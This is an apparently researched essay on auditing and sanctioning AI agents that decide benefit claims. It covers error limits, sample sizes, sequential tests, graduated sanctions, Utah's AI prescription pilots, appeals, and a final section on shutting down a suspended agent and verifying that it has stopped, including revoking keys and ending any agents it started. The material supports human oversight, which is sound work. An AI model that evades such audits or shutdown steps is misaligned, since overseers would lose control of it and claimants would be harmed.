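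*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, rejects human baselines. Its developers argue that a human pass rate depends on how experienced the people are, how much time they get and whether anyone reviews their work, so they base the pass mark on what the work requires. This is a good objection for a general benchmark, where any choice of people would be arbitrary. A benefits office can make a less arbitrary choice by comparing the agent with its own experienced caseworkers, working with their normal time and supervision. But matching those caseworkers is a poor goal if they do the work badly.

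#### The best available alternative

Withdrawing an agent helps claimants only if the fallback does better than the agent. But using the fallback's performance as the pass mark rewards neglect, because an office that lets its experienced caseworkers go weakens the fallback and makes it easier for the agent to pass. The comparison is more useful after an agent fails, when the office has to decide what to do next.

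#### A tolerance for harm

The office can also base the pass mark on the number of people it is willing to see harmed. It might choose 200 a month, for example, if its review team can find and repair that many serious errors. This method keeps attention on claimants and does not depend on past performance, but officials may dislike having to state the acceptable number in public. A percentage limit alone allows more people to be harmed as the caseload grows. At 2%, an agent may harm 200 people if it decides 10,000 claims and 600 if it decides 30,000. An office with a fixed capacity for repairs should therefore limit the number of serious errors as well as the rate.

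### Fifteen serious errors in 500 cases

Suppose a neighbouring region uses an agent to decide 10,000 disability support claims a month. These claims are harder than housing claims, and experienced caseworkers made serious errors in 1.5% of them. The region sets the agent's limit slightly higher, at 2%, because the agent is faster. An auditor marks 500 random cases and finds 15 serious errors, or 3%.

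The Wilson interval gives a range of true error rates that are compatible with this result:

*(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p̂* is the rate in the sample, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If auditors repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. With *p̂* = 0.03 and *n* = 500, the interval runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%. This includes the 2% limit, so the audit has not established that the agent broke it.

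A test only for rates above the limit gives the same answer. An agent whose true rate was exactly 2% would make 15 or more serious errors in about 8% of such samples. The usual test allows at most a 5% risk of wrongly failing that agent, so an agent fails only if it makes 16 or more errors. The original housing audit was much clearer, because an agent exactly at the housing limit would make 22 or more serious errors in fewer than one sample in 1,000.

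#### How many cases the auditor needs

A sample of 500 is too small for this job. An agent with a true rate of 3%, half as high again as the limit, would reach 16 errors in only about 43% of audits. The number of cases needed to catch it more reliably is

*n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²*

where *p₀* is the limit and *p₁* is the rate the auditor wants to detect. For a 5% risk of wrongly failing an agent at the limit, *z₁* is 1.645. For an 80% chance of catching the bad agent, which statisticians call 80% power, *z₂* is 0.842. Telling 3% from 2% then takes about 1,400 cases.

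Small samples also weaken deterrence, because a repair then reduces the provider's chance of failing by less. In the housing example, the provider would lose £6 million if the agent failed, and a proper repair costs £900,000. With 500 cases, a repair that lowers the true rate from 3% to 2% cuts the chance of failing from 43% to 5%, which is worth about £2.3 million to the provider. With 155 cases, the same repair cuts the chance from about 19% to 4%, which is worth about £0.9 million, so the provider barely breaks even.

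#### Showing that an agent is safe

It takes far fewer cases to show that a nearly faultless agent is below the limit. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* cases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 149 cases. A clean run of 149 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) approximates the upper limit on the failure rate as 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

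A good agent may still fail a test that allows no serious errors. One with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, would get through 149 cases without a serious error only 22% of the time. The auditor can allow some errors by taking a larger sample, but this becomes much more expensive near the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control software, needs about 45 runs to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence if none fails, and the number grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches 5%.

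The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that works without detailed assumptions, but concedes that the bound is so cautious that developers might have to abandon models that are safe enough. Certifying that the disability agent's serious error rate is below 2% would take about 3,745 cases with no serious errors using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 149 using the exact calculation. The contract should therefore name the formula, or the parties will argue about it once they know which one favours them.

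### Who has to prove what

The same audit result can keep an agent running or stop it, depending on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must prove that the agent broke the limit, the agent is stopped only if the audit finds at least 16 serious errors in 500 cases. If the deployer must prove that the agent is within the limit, it keeps running only if the audit finds at most 4.

| Serious errors in 500 cases | Regulator must prove failure | Deployer must prove safety |
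|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | keeps running | keeps running |
| 5 to 15 | keeps running | stops |
| 16 or more | stops | stops |

The disability agent made 15, so it keeps running under the first rule and stops under the second. Both verdicts are consistent with the evidence because the auditor has too little of it, and the burden of proof determines who suffers as a result.

The rule also affects how much evidence deployers want collected. When the regulator must prove failure, a deployer with a bad agent benefits from small audits, since an agent with a true rate of 3% passes more than half of them. A deployer that must prove safety has a reason to pay for a bigger sample, because a good agent with a true rate of 1% has only a 44% chance of passing on 500 cases but about 80% on 1,000.

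*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs, passes an agent only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate reaches the required level. This puts the burden of proof on the agent. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies a similar idea before deployment. Experts mark answers from a pilot, and the method uses their marks to test several rules for which answers the AI may release without human review. It then selects the rule expected to automate the most work while keeping the error rate under a set limit. The organisation decides in advance how much risk it will accept that the selected rule breaks this limit.

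The deployer should have to prove safety before an agent starts work and before it resumes after a suspension, because at both points the office can still leave claims with caseworkers. The choice is harder for an agent already in use, because stopping every agent whose deployer cannot prove it safe would shut down many good ones and leave their claims to caseworkers the office may not have. It seems reasonable to ask the regulator to prove failure before a withdrawal, provided the deployer must pay for a larger sample whenever the result falls between 5 and 15 errors.

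#### A penalty that ignores chance

SNAP is the closest real example of a performance sanction with a statistical rule, although it penalises states rather than software. Under eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*, a state owes a penalty only if, for at least the second year in a row, there is a 95% statistical probability that its error rate exceeded 105% of the national rate. The state can appeal, and can ask for relief if an unusual event such as a natural disaster or a staff strike caused the errors.

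Congress kept that rule but added the much larger cost shift, which treats the estimated error rate as exact. A state with a rate below 6% pays none of its benefit costs. The state's share is 5% for rates from 6% to 7.99%, 10% for rates from 8% to 9.99%, and 15% for rates of 10% or more. Some states with the highest rates are temporarily exempt. For a state that issued $1 billion in benefits with an error rate of 13%, the older penalty would be $7 million if the government could prove the excess. The new charge would be $150 million, and the government would not have to prove the excess.

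Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, show how much the new charge depends on luck. In fiscal year 2023, reviewers examined between 155 and 428 cases per state. A typical 95% confidence interval was about 4.4 percentage points wide, more than twice the width of the middle bands. Illinois had an error rate of 9.91%, and with a new sample it would have had a 51% chance of owing 10% of benefit costs and a 46% chance of owing 15%. Over four years, 43 states had rates in at least two different bands.

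Bauer and Schanzenbach want Congress to repeal the cost shift and don't think that using the confidence interval would be enough. Larger samples would help, but they take a lot of work to review. The government estimates that one case review takes about nine hours, so the 1,400 cases needed for the disability agent would take about 12,600 hours.

The charge may also be leading states to adopt AI. In Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), Rebecca Plevin reports that states facing penalties are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to find likely mistakes before paying benefits. At current sample sizes, a typical state's measured error rate could move by up to three percentage points from one year to the next through chance alone. An official who bought such a system could easily credit it with an improvement that was due to chance.

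### Two hundred agents at once

A regulator that tests many agents will fail some of them by chance, even if each test is fair. If 200 agents are exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of failing wrongly, about 10 will fail in each round. Their providers could then correctly argue that about 10 failures would be expected even if no agent had broken the limit.

This is the worst case, because an agent well below the limit is unlikely to fail. An agent with a true rate of 1% would make 16 serious errors in 500 cases less than once in 10,000 audits. Almost all wrongful failures happen to agents close to the limit, so a provider can protect itself by keeping its agent's error rate well below it.

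The regulator could require stronger evidence before failing an agent. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a wrongful failure by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any wrongful failure among the 200 agents at or below 5%. Each agent would then fail only if it made at least 23 serious errors. But an agent with a true error rate of 3% would be caught in about 3% of audits instead of 43%, and an agent at twice the limit would still pass almost three times out of four. That is far too lenient on providers when the service can cost people their income.

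A retest works better. If the regulator draws a fresh sample of 500 cases for each agent that fails and acts only on a second failure, the expected number of wrongful failures drops from 10 to about 0.5. But the retest delays action. Ten caseworkers, with two marking each case at 40 minutes per decision, could finish about 260 cases a week, so each retest would take about two weeks. Bad agents would also stay in use longer. With monthly audits, an agent with a true error rate of 3% would last about 5.4 rounds on average before failing both tests, compared with 2.3 rounds if one failure were enough. Each extra month would bring 100 more serious errors than the limit allows.

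The regulator can reduce that problem by restricting the agent during the retest. It can also enlarge the second sample. With 1,400 cases, the retest would catch 80% of agents with a true rate of 3%, but marking would take more than five weeks.

### Checking often and on several measures

The same problem arises when an auditor tests one agent repeatedly. An agent exactly at the limit, with a 5% chance of failing each separate monthly test, has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first bad one would raise that chance further.

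Sequential tests allow an auditor to look after every case without raising the risk of a wrongful failure. Many of them use e-values, which *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines as non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. For the disability agent, that hypothesis is that the true rate is no higher than 2%. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and changes it after each case:

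- after a serious error, multiply by 0.03/0.02 = 1.5
- after any other case, multiply by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99

If the true rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The auditor fails the agent if the score ever reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the accepted risk of 5%. After 15 serious errors in 500 cases, the score is about 3, which is weak evidence for failing the agent.

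An agent with a true rate of 3% would reach 20 after about 1,400 cases on average, or more than five weeks of marking. One with a true rate of 5% would reach it after about 300 cases, or little more than a week. The test is therefore quickest when the agent is doing the most harm. However, it requires more evidence at any given point. After 500 cases, for example, it would require 20 serious errors, compared with 16 for the single test.

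*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that e-values also control the risk of a false alarm when auditors choose their next cases based on what they have found. An auditor who noticed several errors among claimants with mental illness could look at more of their claims and still have a valid test, as long as the auditor set the hypothesis and the multipliers for each case before marking it. The hypothesis would have to be about that group, because a sample full of difficult claims is weak evidence of the overall error rate.

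With three knock-out measures, the auditor can keep the overall risk of a wrongful failure at 5% by testing each at a 1.67% significance level. Detecting a serious-error rate of 3% with 80% power would then take about 1,950 cases instead of 1,400, adding about two weeks. That delay is tolerable, but with 20 measures it would be much longer.

### When old scores stop counting

Withdrawing an agent protects people whose claims it has yet to decide, but the decision to withdraw it is based on a score from past cases. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because the test could have used different questions.

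The distinction matters even if the region marks every case. Suppose it checks all 10,000 claims from one month and finds 210 serious errors, or 2.1%. The agent exceeded the limit that month, but an agent with an underlying rate of exactly 2% would make at least 210 errors in about one month in four. The contract should specify whether the limit applies to the month's claims or to the agent's underlying rate. Compensation should depend on the month's errors, but the underlying rate is a better basis for withdrawal because it is a better guide to what the agent will do next.

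Past scores also become less useful when the agent changes. A new model may misread documents that the old one read correctly, so the auditor should restart the sequential score at 1 whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. Otherwise, hundreds of good decisions by the old version could hide the new version's first errors.

The mix of claims may also change. Suppose the disability agent makes serious errors in 1% of renewals and 6% of new claims. If 80% of claims are renewals, its overall error rate is 2%. If a factory closes and new claims rise from 20% to 40% of the total, the rate rises to 3%, even though the agent works exactly as before. SNAP's older penalty includes a similar allowance. The eCFR lists significant caseload growth, such as 15%, among the possible grounds for relief.

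The provider would have a fair complaint if the region treated this as a decline in quality. To address it, the region could also report a figure that weights the two kinds of claim by their shares when the parties signed the contract. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses a comparable approach for models that predict which borrowers will default. Its monitor takes each month's total number of defaults as given and tests whether the model still separates riskier loans from safer ones, so a general rise in defaults does not trigger an alarm by itself.

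But claimants still suffer from the extra errors, whatever caused them. The adjusted figure can determine whether the provider pays a penalty, but the actual error rate should determine whether the agent may keep handling new claims. These extra errors are also why a test before deployment cannot replace continued auditing. NIST researchers wrote in March 2026 that evaluations before deployment are valuable, but that there is a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings.

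### Comparing the agent with its fallback

Suppose a larger audit confirms that the disability agent's true rate of serious errors is 3%. On 10,000 claims a month, it makes 300 serious errors. Caseworkers would make serious errors in 1.5% of claims, but the region has only enough of them to decide 6,000 a month. They would make 90 serious errors and leave 4,000 people waiting.

Withdrawing the agent therefore avoids 210 serious errors and causes 4,000 delays in the first month. It is worthwhile if

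*(E₁ − E₂) × w > D × d*

where *E₁* and *E₂* are the serious errors made by the agent and the staff, *D* is the number of delayed claims, *w* is the harm from a serious error and *d* is the harm from a delay. Since 4,000 divided by 210 is about 19, withdrawal pays only if one serious error is worse than about 19 delays.

That is easy to accept when the wait is a few days, because a short delay is mostly an annoyance, while losing a month's disability support can mean missing the rent. But if the region doesn't hire anyone, 4,000 more claims will join the queue every month. After three months, 12,000 people will be waiting, which is two months' work for the caseworkers, and each delay will do much more harm than at the start.

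The figure of 210 also overstates the benefit of withdrawal. It counts as avoided 60 errors that caseworkers will probably make when they reach the 4,000 waiting claims. If they eventually decide all 10,000 claims, they make 150 serious errors, so withdrawal avoids 150 rather than 210, and the threshold rises to about 27 delays. A long delay can also be a serious error under the scorecard. If more than 150 of the 4,000 waiting claimants, or about 4%, were eligible and lost a month's support because of the wait, withdrawal would cause more serious errors than it prevented.

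The comparison needs good figures for the staff as well as the agent. Showing that an agent with a true rate of 3% is worse than caseworkers with a true rate of 1.5% takes about 1,200 marked cases from each, at the same 5% risk and 80% power as before. Smaller differences take far more cases. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, used a cautious test to identify the best of several actions. When the best action succeeded 6 percentage points more often than the next, the test almost never confirmed that it was the best, even after 512 attempts at each action.

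The region could also divide the work, giving 6,000 claims to its caseworkers and leaving 4,000 with the agent. If both kept their usual error rates, they would make 210 serious errors, 90 fewer than the agent alone, and nobody would wait longer. If the caseworkers took the new claims first, the reduction would probably be larger, because those are the claims the agent most often gets wrong. Serious errors would still exceed the limit, so the region would need to hire staff or have the agent repaired. But it could start dividing the work the next morning, without first deciding how many delays it would accept to prevent one serious error.

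## Warnings, reduced authority, suspension and appeal

The region with the failing disability agent could give 6,000 claims a month to its caseworkers without withdrawing the agent. A buyer has several such options between ignoring a bad score and ending an agent's permission to operate, and it is more likely to act on a bad score if it writes them down in advance.

### Why milder sanctions help

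Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the classic argument for graduated sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about how governments enforce rules on business. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic, such as closing a firm, seldom uses it, because closure destroys jobs and services and looks excessive for most offences. Firms know this and take the threat less seriously. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator starts with persuasion and warnings, imposes penalties if the firm does not respond, and revokes the licences of only the few firms that resist everything else. When a firm cooperates, the regulator returns to milder measures.

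In the earlier case, audits expose the housing agent's faults half the time, withdrawal costs the provider £6 million and a repair costs £900,000. If the benefits office fears the disruption and withdraws the agent after only one in ten exposed failures, the provider's expected loss is £300,000, so it doesn't make the repair. If the office also suspends the agent after another eight in ten, at a cost to the provider of £2 million each time, the expected loss rises to £1.1 million and the provider does better to make the repair.

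For AI agents, the pyramid should be changed so that the office doesn't wait for a warning to fail before restricting an agent that is causing serious harm. It can warn the provider and restrict the agent on the same day. A warning may persuade the provider to act, but the agent will keep making the same errors in the meantime. Cutting its permissions protects claimants immediately, whether or not the provider cooperates.

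### Six steps for the housing agent

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Evidence for a tougher step | Evidence for a milder step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published warning | An audited miss on an ordinary measure, or an unclear result on serious errors | Head of the office | 4 weeks | A fresh sample confirms the miss | A fresh sample meets the required level |
| Correction plan | A confirmed miss on an ordinary measure | Head of the office, on the auditor's advice | 8 weeks | The provider misses the deadline, or a new sample still falls short | A new sample meets the required level |
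| Human approval of every refusal | A failed plan, or a provisional failure on serious errors | Service manager | 4 weeks | Staff approve planted errors, or the auditor confirms the failure | The agent's own proposals meet the limit |
| Narrower tasks | Errors concentrated in one kind of claim | Service manager, using the auditor's breakdown | 13 weeks | The remaining claims also miss the limit | The agent passes on copies of the claims it lost |
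| Suspension | A confirmed knock-out failure, or a danger that cannot wait | Automatic after a confirmed failure, otherwise the head of the office | 12 weeks | The agent fails a retest, or no repair arrives | A fresh sample meets the limit, and the agent resumes with human approval |
| Withdrawal | A failed retest, a second suspension within a year, or a false report by the provider | Head of the office | None | Not applicable | A new decision to admit the agent |

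If a time limit expires without the evidence for a milder step, the agent moves to the tougher one, so a manager cannot delay the stricter restriction by doing nothing. Each move to a milder step needs a signature from the person who decides. The independent official can still approve a short exception to an automatic suspension if the available staff would do worse than the agent.

As long as caseworkers have to approve the agent's refusals, the auditor should score the agent's proposals before caseworkers correct them. Otherwise, careful staff could make a bad agent look repaired, and the office would restore its authority while it was still making harmful decisions.

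### Reducing an agent's authority

*Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a September 2026 opinion piece in FedScoop by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, proposes three levels of authority for AI in US federal agencies. Advisory AI reads approved information and proposes outputs for a person to act on. Bounded agents take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment, with short-lived credentials and full logs. Consequential agents can alter important records, write to outsiders without review, run code on live systems or make decisions with legal or financial effects. Before an agency grants this last level, Tsipursky wants independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring and a quick way to revoke credentials. Each agent would also have an authority statement listing its credentials, its data access and the actions it can take without human approval.

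Tsipursky's levels describe how agents gain authority, but the office can also use them to take it away. The housing agent refuses claims and writes to claimants without review, so it is a consequential agent. The office could reduce it to a bounded agent that enters income figures in a draft file, where staff can undo its work, or to an adviser that cannot change anything. The office could also make smaller cuts, such as removing the agent's permission to refuse claims, no longer assigning it incomplete applications or capping it at 200 claims a day. Regulators can rarely restrict a human business so precisely or so quickly. The authority statement helps because staff can compare it with the agent's actual account permissions. Tsipursky names no score at which an agent should lose a level, so an agency would also need a scorecard.

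The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) uses four levels: observe, advise, act with approval and act autonomously. An agent that acts with approval would send a refusal as soon as a caseworker clicked a button. An agent that only advises cannot write to any system, so the caseworker would have to open the claim and enter the refusal. This is slower, but makes it harder to approve a refusal without reading it.

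Gartner also predicts in its release that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents. The figure is a share of enterprises, not of agents, so a company that put one of its 50 agents back under human approval would presumably count. The forecast is also about incidents, so it gives little idea of how many agents will lose authority because of an audited score. Gartner gives no method for the forecast and sells advice on the problem it predicts.

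The forecast that 40% of enterprises will demote autonomous agents by 2027 is also hard to reconcile with an earlier survey of 360 IT application leaders. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, although 75% were piloting, deploying or already using agents of some kind (Gartner, 2025). For the forecast to be right, either adoption must have grown very quickly or "autonomous" must have a looser meaning in the forecast than in the survey.

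### Making human approval work

Human approval is the step most likely to exist only on paper. Utah published a draft law on November 24, 2026 that would define meaningful review of AI in medicine. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed professional would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reached them, with the authority to change or reject it. Five practices would not count:

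- spot checks that cover only some of the outputs
- a review that takes place once the patient already has the result
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- a default under which the result takes effect if no clinician intervenes
- a review by someone too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each case

The draft covers only clinical AI and may change, but a benefits office that is short of staff would be tempted by all five. Suppose the housing agent refuses a fifth of the 3,080 claims it receives each week, or about 620. At 40 minutes each, proper reviews would take about 410 hours a week, which would require 12 full-time caseworkers. If the office assigns four, they will have less than 14 minutes for each refusal. The office should do this calculation before it orders human approval. If it can't spare the staff, it should give the agent fewer claims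 or suspend it.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has been using similar steps to widen an AI system's authority. Doctronic, a health technology company, offers a system that renews prescriptions for medicines a clinician has already prescribed. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, relaxes the state's licensing rules for 12 months so that the system can authorise renewals. The system may not handle controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

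The agreement has three phases. In the first, physicians review every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made. In the third, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports with the numbers of accepted and denied requests, how often physicians agreed, and a random selection of cases. It must also report complaints and any patient harm it learns of.

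If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the state can demand fuller reports and a correction plan, and an inadequate plan voids the agreement. Either Doctronic or the state's AI office can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The permission itself is temporary and lapses at the end of its term unless the state extends it. The benefits office could likewise give its agent a permission that expires every year.

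The weakness of the Doctronic agreement is that it names benchmarks, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the system, without setting required levels. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, clinical tools ordinarily have to reach a numeric agreement rate before they advance, and a missed benchmark stops the advance. The Doctronic agreement does not state that rate or set any result that would send the system back a phase.

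Doctronic could originally move to the second phase after 250 cases in total, but the state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines and must approve the move. This is sensible because a good record on blood pressure pills is poor evidence about antidepressants. Even 250 cases without an error would show only that the error rate was probably below about 1.2%. The state also removed butalbital (an ingredient in some headache medicines) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats) from the list.

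#### A request to suspend the pilot

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may remain on outdated treatment for months or years. The board can only advise, and the state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

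The refusal was reasonable if physicians were reviewing renewals properly, and some evidence suggests they were. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. Physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, so they were not simply approving everything. The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of those.

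Doctronic also gives a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one accepted it. Apparently a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it, although the state has started an independent review.

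About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. If it does, results from the earlier, more cautious version should not count towards promoting the new one.

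The pilot has also been smaller than its publicity suggests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data published by the radio station KUER showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. If only completed renewals count, at most two groups of medicines can have reached 250.

Utah has used the same approach for other companies, including Nolla Health, whose system prescribes acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then review at least 10% each month. Nolla met with the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

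### Delay and capture

The main objection to a series of steps is that people suffer while the office works through them. If the housing agent spent the full time on each of the first four steps, it would stay in use for 29 weeks. If none of the restrictions worked, it would harm about 625 more people in that time than experienced caseworkers would. So a provisional failure on serious errors leads straight to human approval, and a confirmed failure leads straight to suspension. Slow steps are acceptable for an agent that refers slightly too few difficult cases to staff.

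A provider could also use the steps to delay withdrawal, by repairing the agent just enough to pass a retest and then letting it get worse again. The office can discourage this by withdrawing any agent that is suspended twice within a year.

Capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the firms it is supposed to control, is harder to prevent. Warnings and correction plans require many meetings, and an official who has spent a year helping a provider repair an agent may come to see keeping it in use as a personal success. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to have the regulator's information, a seat in the negotiations and the power to take enforcement action. The benefits office could give a tenants' organisation the audit results and the correction plan, and let it challenge lenient decisions. Utah's use of a physician chosen by the medical board is a modest version of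 the same idea. An outside group can run out of time or money, though, so the office still needs automatic steps.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

The provider has rights in this procedure because it could lose money and its reputation. The agent's logs are evidence, but the agent itself has no rights. If a regulator gives the order, the benefits office should also have a hearing, since it must replace the service. Claimants could suffer from either decision, and the tenants' organisation can speak for them.

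The provider's protection depends on the arrangement. Companies in Utah's pilots have no property right in taking part, and the state doesn't need a reason to remove them. That is fair for a temporary exemption from the law. A provider that has built a service under a contract worth millions can reasonably expect more protection, and may charge a higher price without it.

The notice should state which measure the agent failed, the required level, the result, the proposed step and the date it takes effect. The provider should also receive a list of the claims that the auditor marked as serious errors, with reasons but without names, and have ten working days to challenge them. The housing agent fails if it makes 16 or more serious errors in 2,000 claims, a threshold that carries a 5% risk of wrongly failing an agent whose true error rate is at the limit. The auditor found 22, so the provider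 has to overturn at least seven to pass.

People who did not mark the disputed claims the first time should re-mark them along with a random selection of claims the auditor accepted, without knowing which are which. If they re-marked only the claims the provider disputed, the error count could fall but not rise, which is the same problem as with Doctronic's 97%.

The office then gives written reasons that answer the provider's objections and explain why a milder step would not be enough. The provider can appeal to a panel of people who had no part in the decision, such as an official from another department, a statistician and someone nominated by the tenants' organisation. The panel can correct the count or replace the sanction with a milder or tougher one. It cannot change the pass mark, which the provider accepted when it signed the contract.

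#### Suspending before the hearing

A hearing should normally come before the sanction. The office should suspend the agent first when

*q × H > (1 − q) × M*

where *q* is the probability that the finding is right, *H* is the harm the agent would do while everyone waited for the hearing, and *M* is the harm from suspending a sound agent for the same period.

If the housing agent kept running during a six-week hearing, it would harm about 130 more people than caseworkers would. A mistaken suspension would cost the provider its fees, which the office could repay, and some claimants would wait longer for a decision. Even if the office considered a mistaken suspension ten times as harmful as leaving a bad agent running, it should suspend the agent before the hearing whenever it was more than 91% sure of the finding. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain 22 serious errors, so the main doubt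 is whether the auditor marked the claims correctly. The ten-day challenge period, during which caseworkers approve refusals, should resolve most of that doubt.

The office may have to suspend an agent on weaker evidence, such as a sudden rise in complaints. That suspension should end after ten working days unless the auditor finds evidence to support it.

### The housing agent, from warning to withdrawal

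Suppose the third quarter ends on September 30, 2027. The provider submits its figures in mid-October, and the auditor then draws the sample.

| Date | What happens | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| November 15, 2027 | The auditor provisionally reports 22 serious errors in 2,000 claims. The office publishes a warning and sends the provider the evidence. | Approve claims, while a caseworker confirms each refusal |
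| November 29 | The provider has challenged five claims and lost all five, so the auditor confirms the failure. Caseworkers have also approved 18 of 20 planted wrong refusals. The office suspends the agent, gives written reasons and sets a deadline of February 21. | Nothing |
| December 13 | The provider appeals against the suspension. | Nothing |
| January 10, 2028 | The panel upholds the suspension. | Nothing |
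| January 17 | The provider delivers a repaired version. | Process copies of new claims |
| February 21 | The auditor reports 18 serious errors in a new sample of 2,000 claims. The office gives notice that it intends to withdraw the agent. | Nothing |
| March 13 | After considering the provider's reply, the head of the office signs the withdrawal order. | Nothing |
| April 24 | The panel dismisses the provider's appeal against withdrawal. | Nothing |

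The provider's challenge in November could not have changed the result. Even if the provider had won all five claims, 17 serious errors would have remained, and 16 were enough to fail.

The procedure takes 17 weeks from the warning to the withdrawal order. If the agent kept its full authority throughout, it would harm about 370 more people than experienced caseworkers would. Because the office suspends it after two weeks, the figure is at most about 43, and lower if the caseworkers catch any of the wrong refusals. The final appeal takes another six weeks, but the agent is already out of use, so its errors put no more claimants at risk while the provider argues its case.

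## Switching the agent off and checking that it has stopped

The housing agent is supposed to do nothing from November 29, 2027, but the suspension order does not itself stop the software. Staff have to cut the agent off from its work and then check that it has stopped. Suppose it has 900 open claims that morning. It has not yet decided 750, including 250 that are waiting for claimants' documents, and it has approved the other 150, but the office has not paid them. There are also 340 letters waiting in a queue.

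### The shutdown in order

The office needs a register of every agent it runs, listing each agent's copies, accounts, keys and tools. Without one, staff would have to search for these while the agent kept working.

| Step | What staff do | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Find every copy | Look up the live agent, test versions and backups | Compare the register with the accounts in each system |
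| Stop new work | Send new applications to caseworkers | Nothing enters the agent's queue |
| Settle unfinished claims | Give caseworkers the 750 undecided claims, and complete or cancel the 150 payments | Each claim has a named caseworker |
| Revoke credentials | Disable the agent's accounts, keys and tokens | A test login with each one fails |
| Cancel scheduled jobs | Hold the 340 letters for a caseworker to read, and delete automatic reminders | The queue and the schedule are empty |
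| Stop agents it started | End their tasks and disable their accounts | No task traces back to the housing agent |
| Disconnect tools | Remove its links to income records, email and payments | Each system lists no connection |
| Preserve logs | Lock the logs, and copy the agent's instructions and settings | The auditor can open the copies |
| Deal with memory and data | Seal what the agent stored about claimants, and delete it when the law and any appeal allow | The provider confirms in writing what it holds |
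| Verify | Read the logs of every system the agent used | No activity appears after the stop |

The hand-over comes early because the agent's queue may be the only list of who is waiting for what. Staff should also copy the agent's working memory before they end its processes, since some systems erase it when the software stops.

The office has two weeks to prepare between the auditor's provisional report and the suspension. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix recommends first reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity. The review might show that the housing agent sends income figures to the region's fraud team every night, a link that nobody entered in the register. Bourgault also advises deactivating an agent without fully removing it, so that staff can restore it quickly. The benefits office should keep that option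 until the panel dismisses the provider's last appeal on April 24, 2028, but the stored copy should have no working credentials. The register should also include the repaired version that runs on copies of new claims from January. It cannot decide anything, but it holds people's income details, and staff could easily forget about it after the February audit.

#### Keys, tokens and shared accounts

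An agent often gains access to another system with an API key, a secret code that identifies the program making a request. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that each agent should have its own key. If the housing agent shared a key with the agent that books appointments, revoking that key would stop both, so the office might hesitate to do it.

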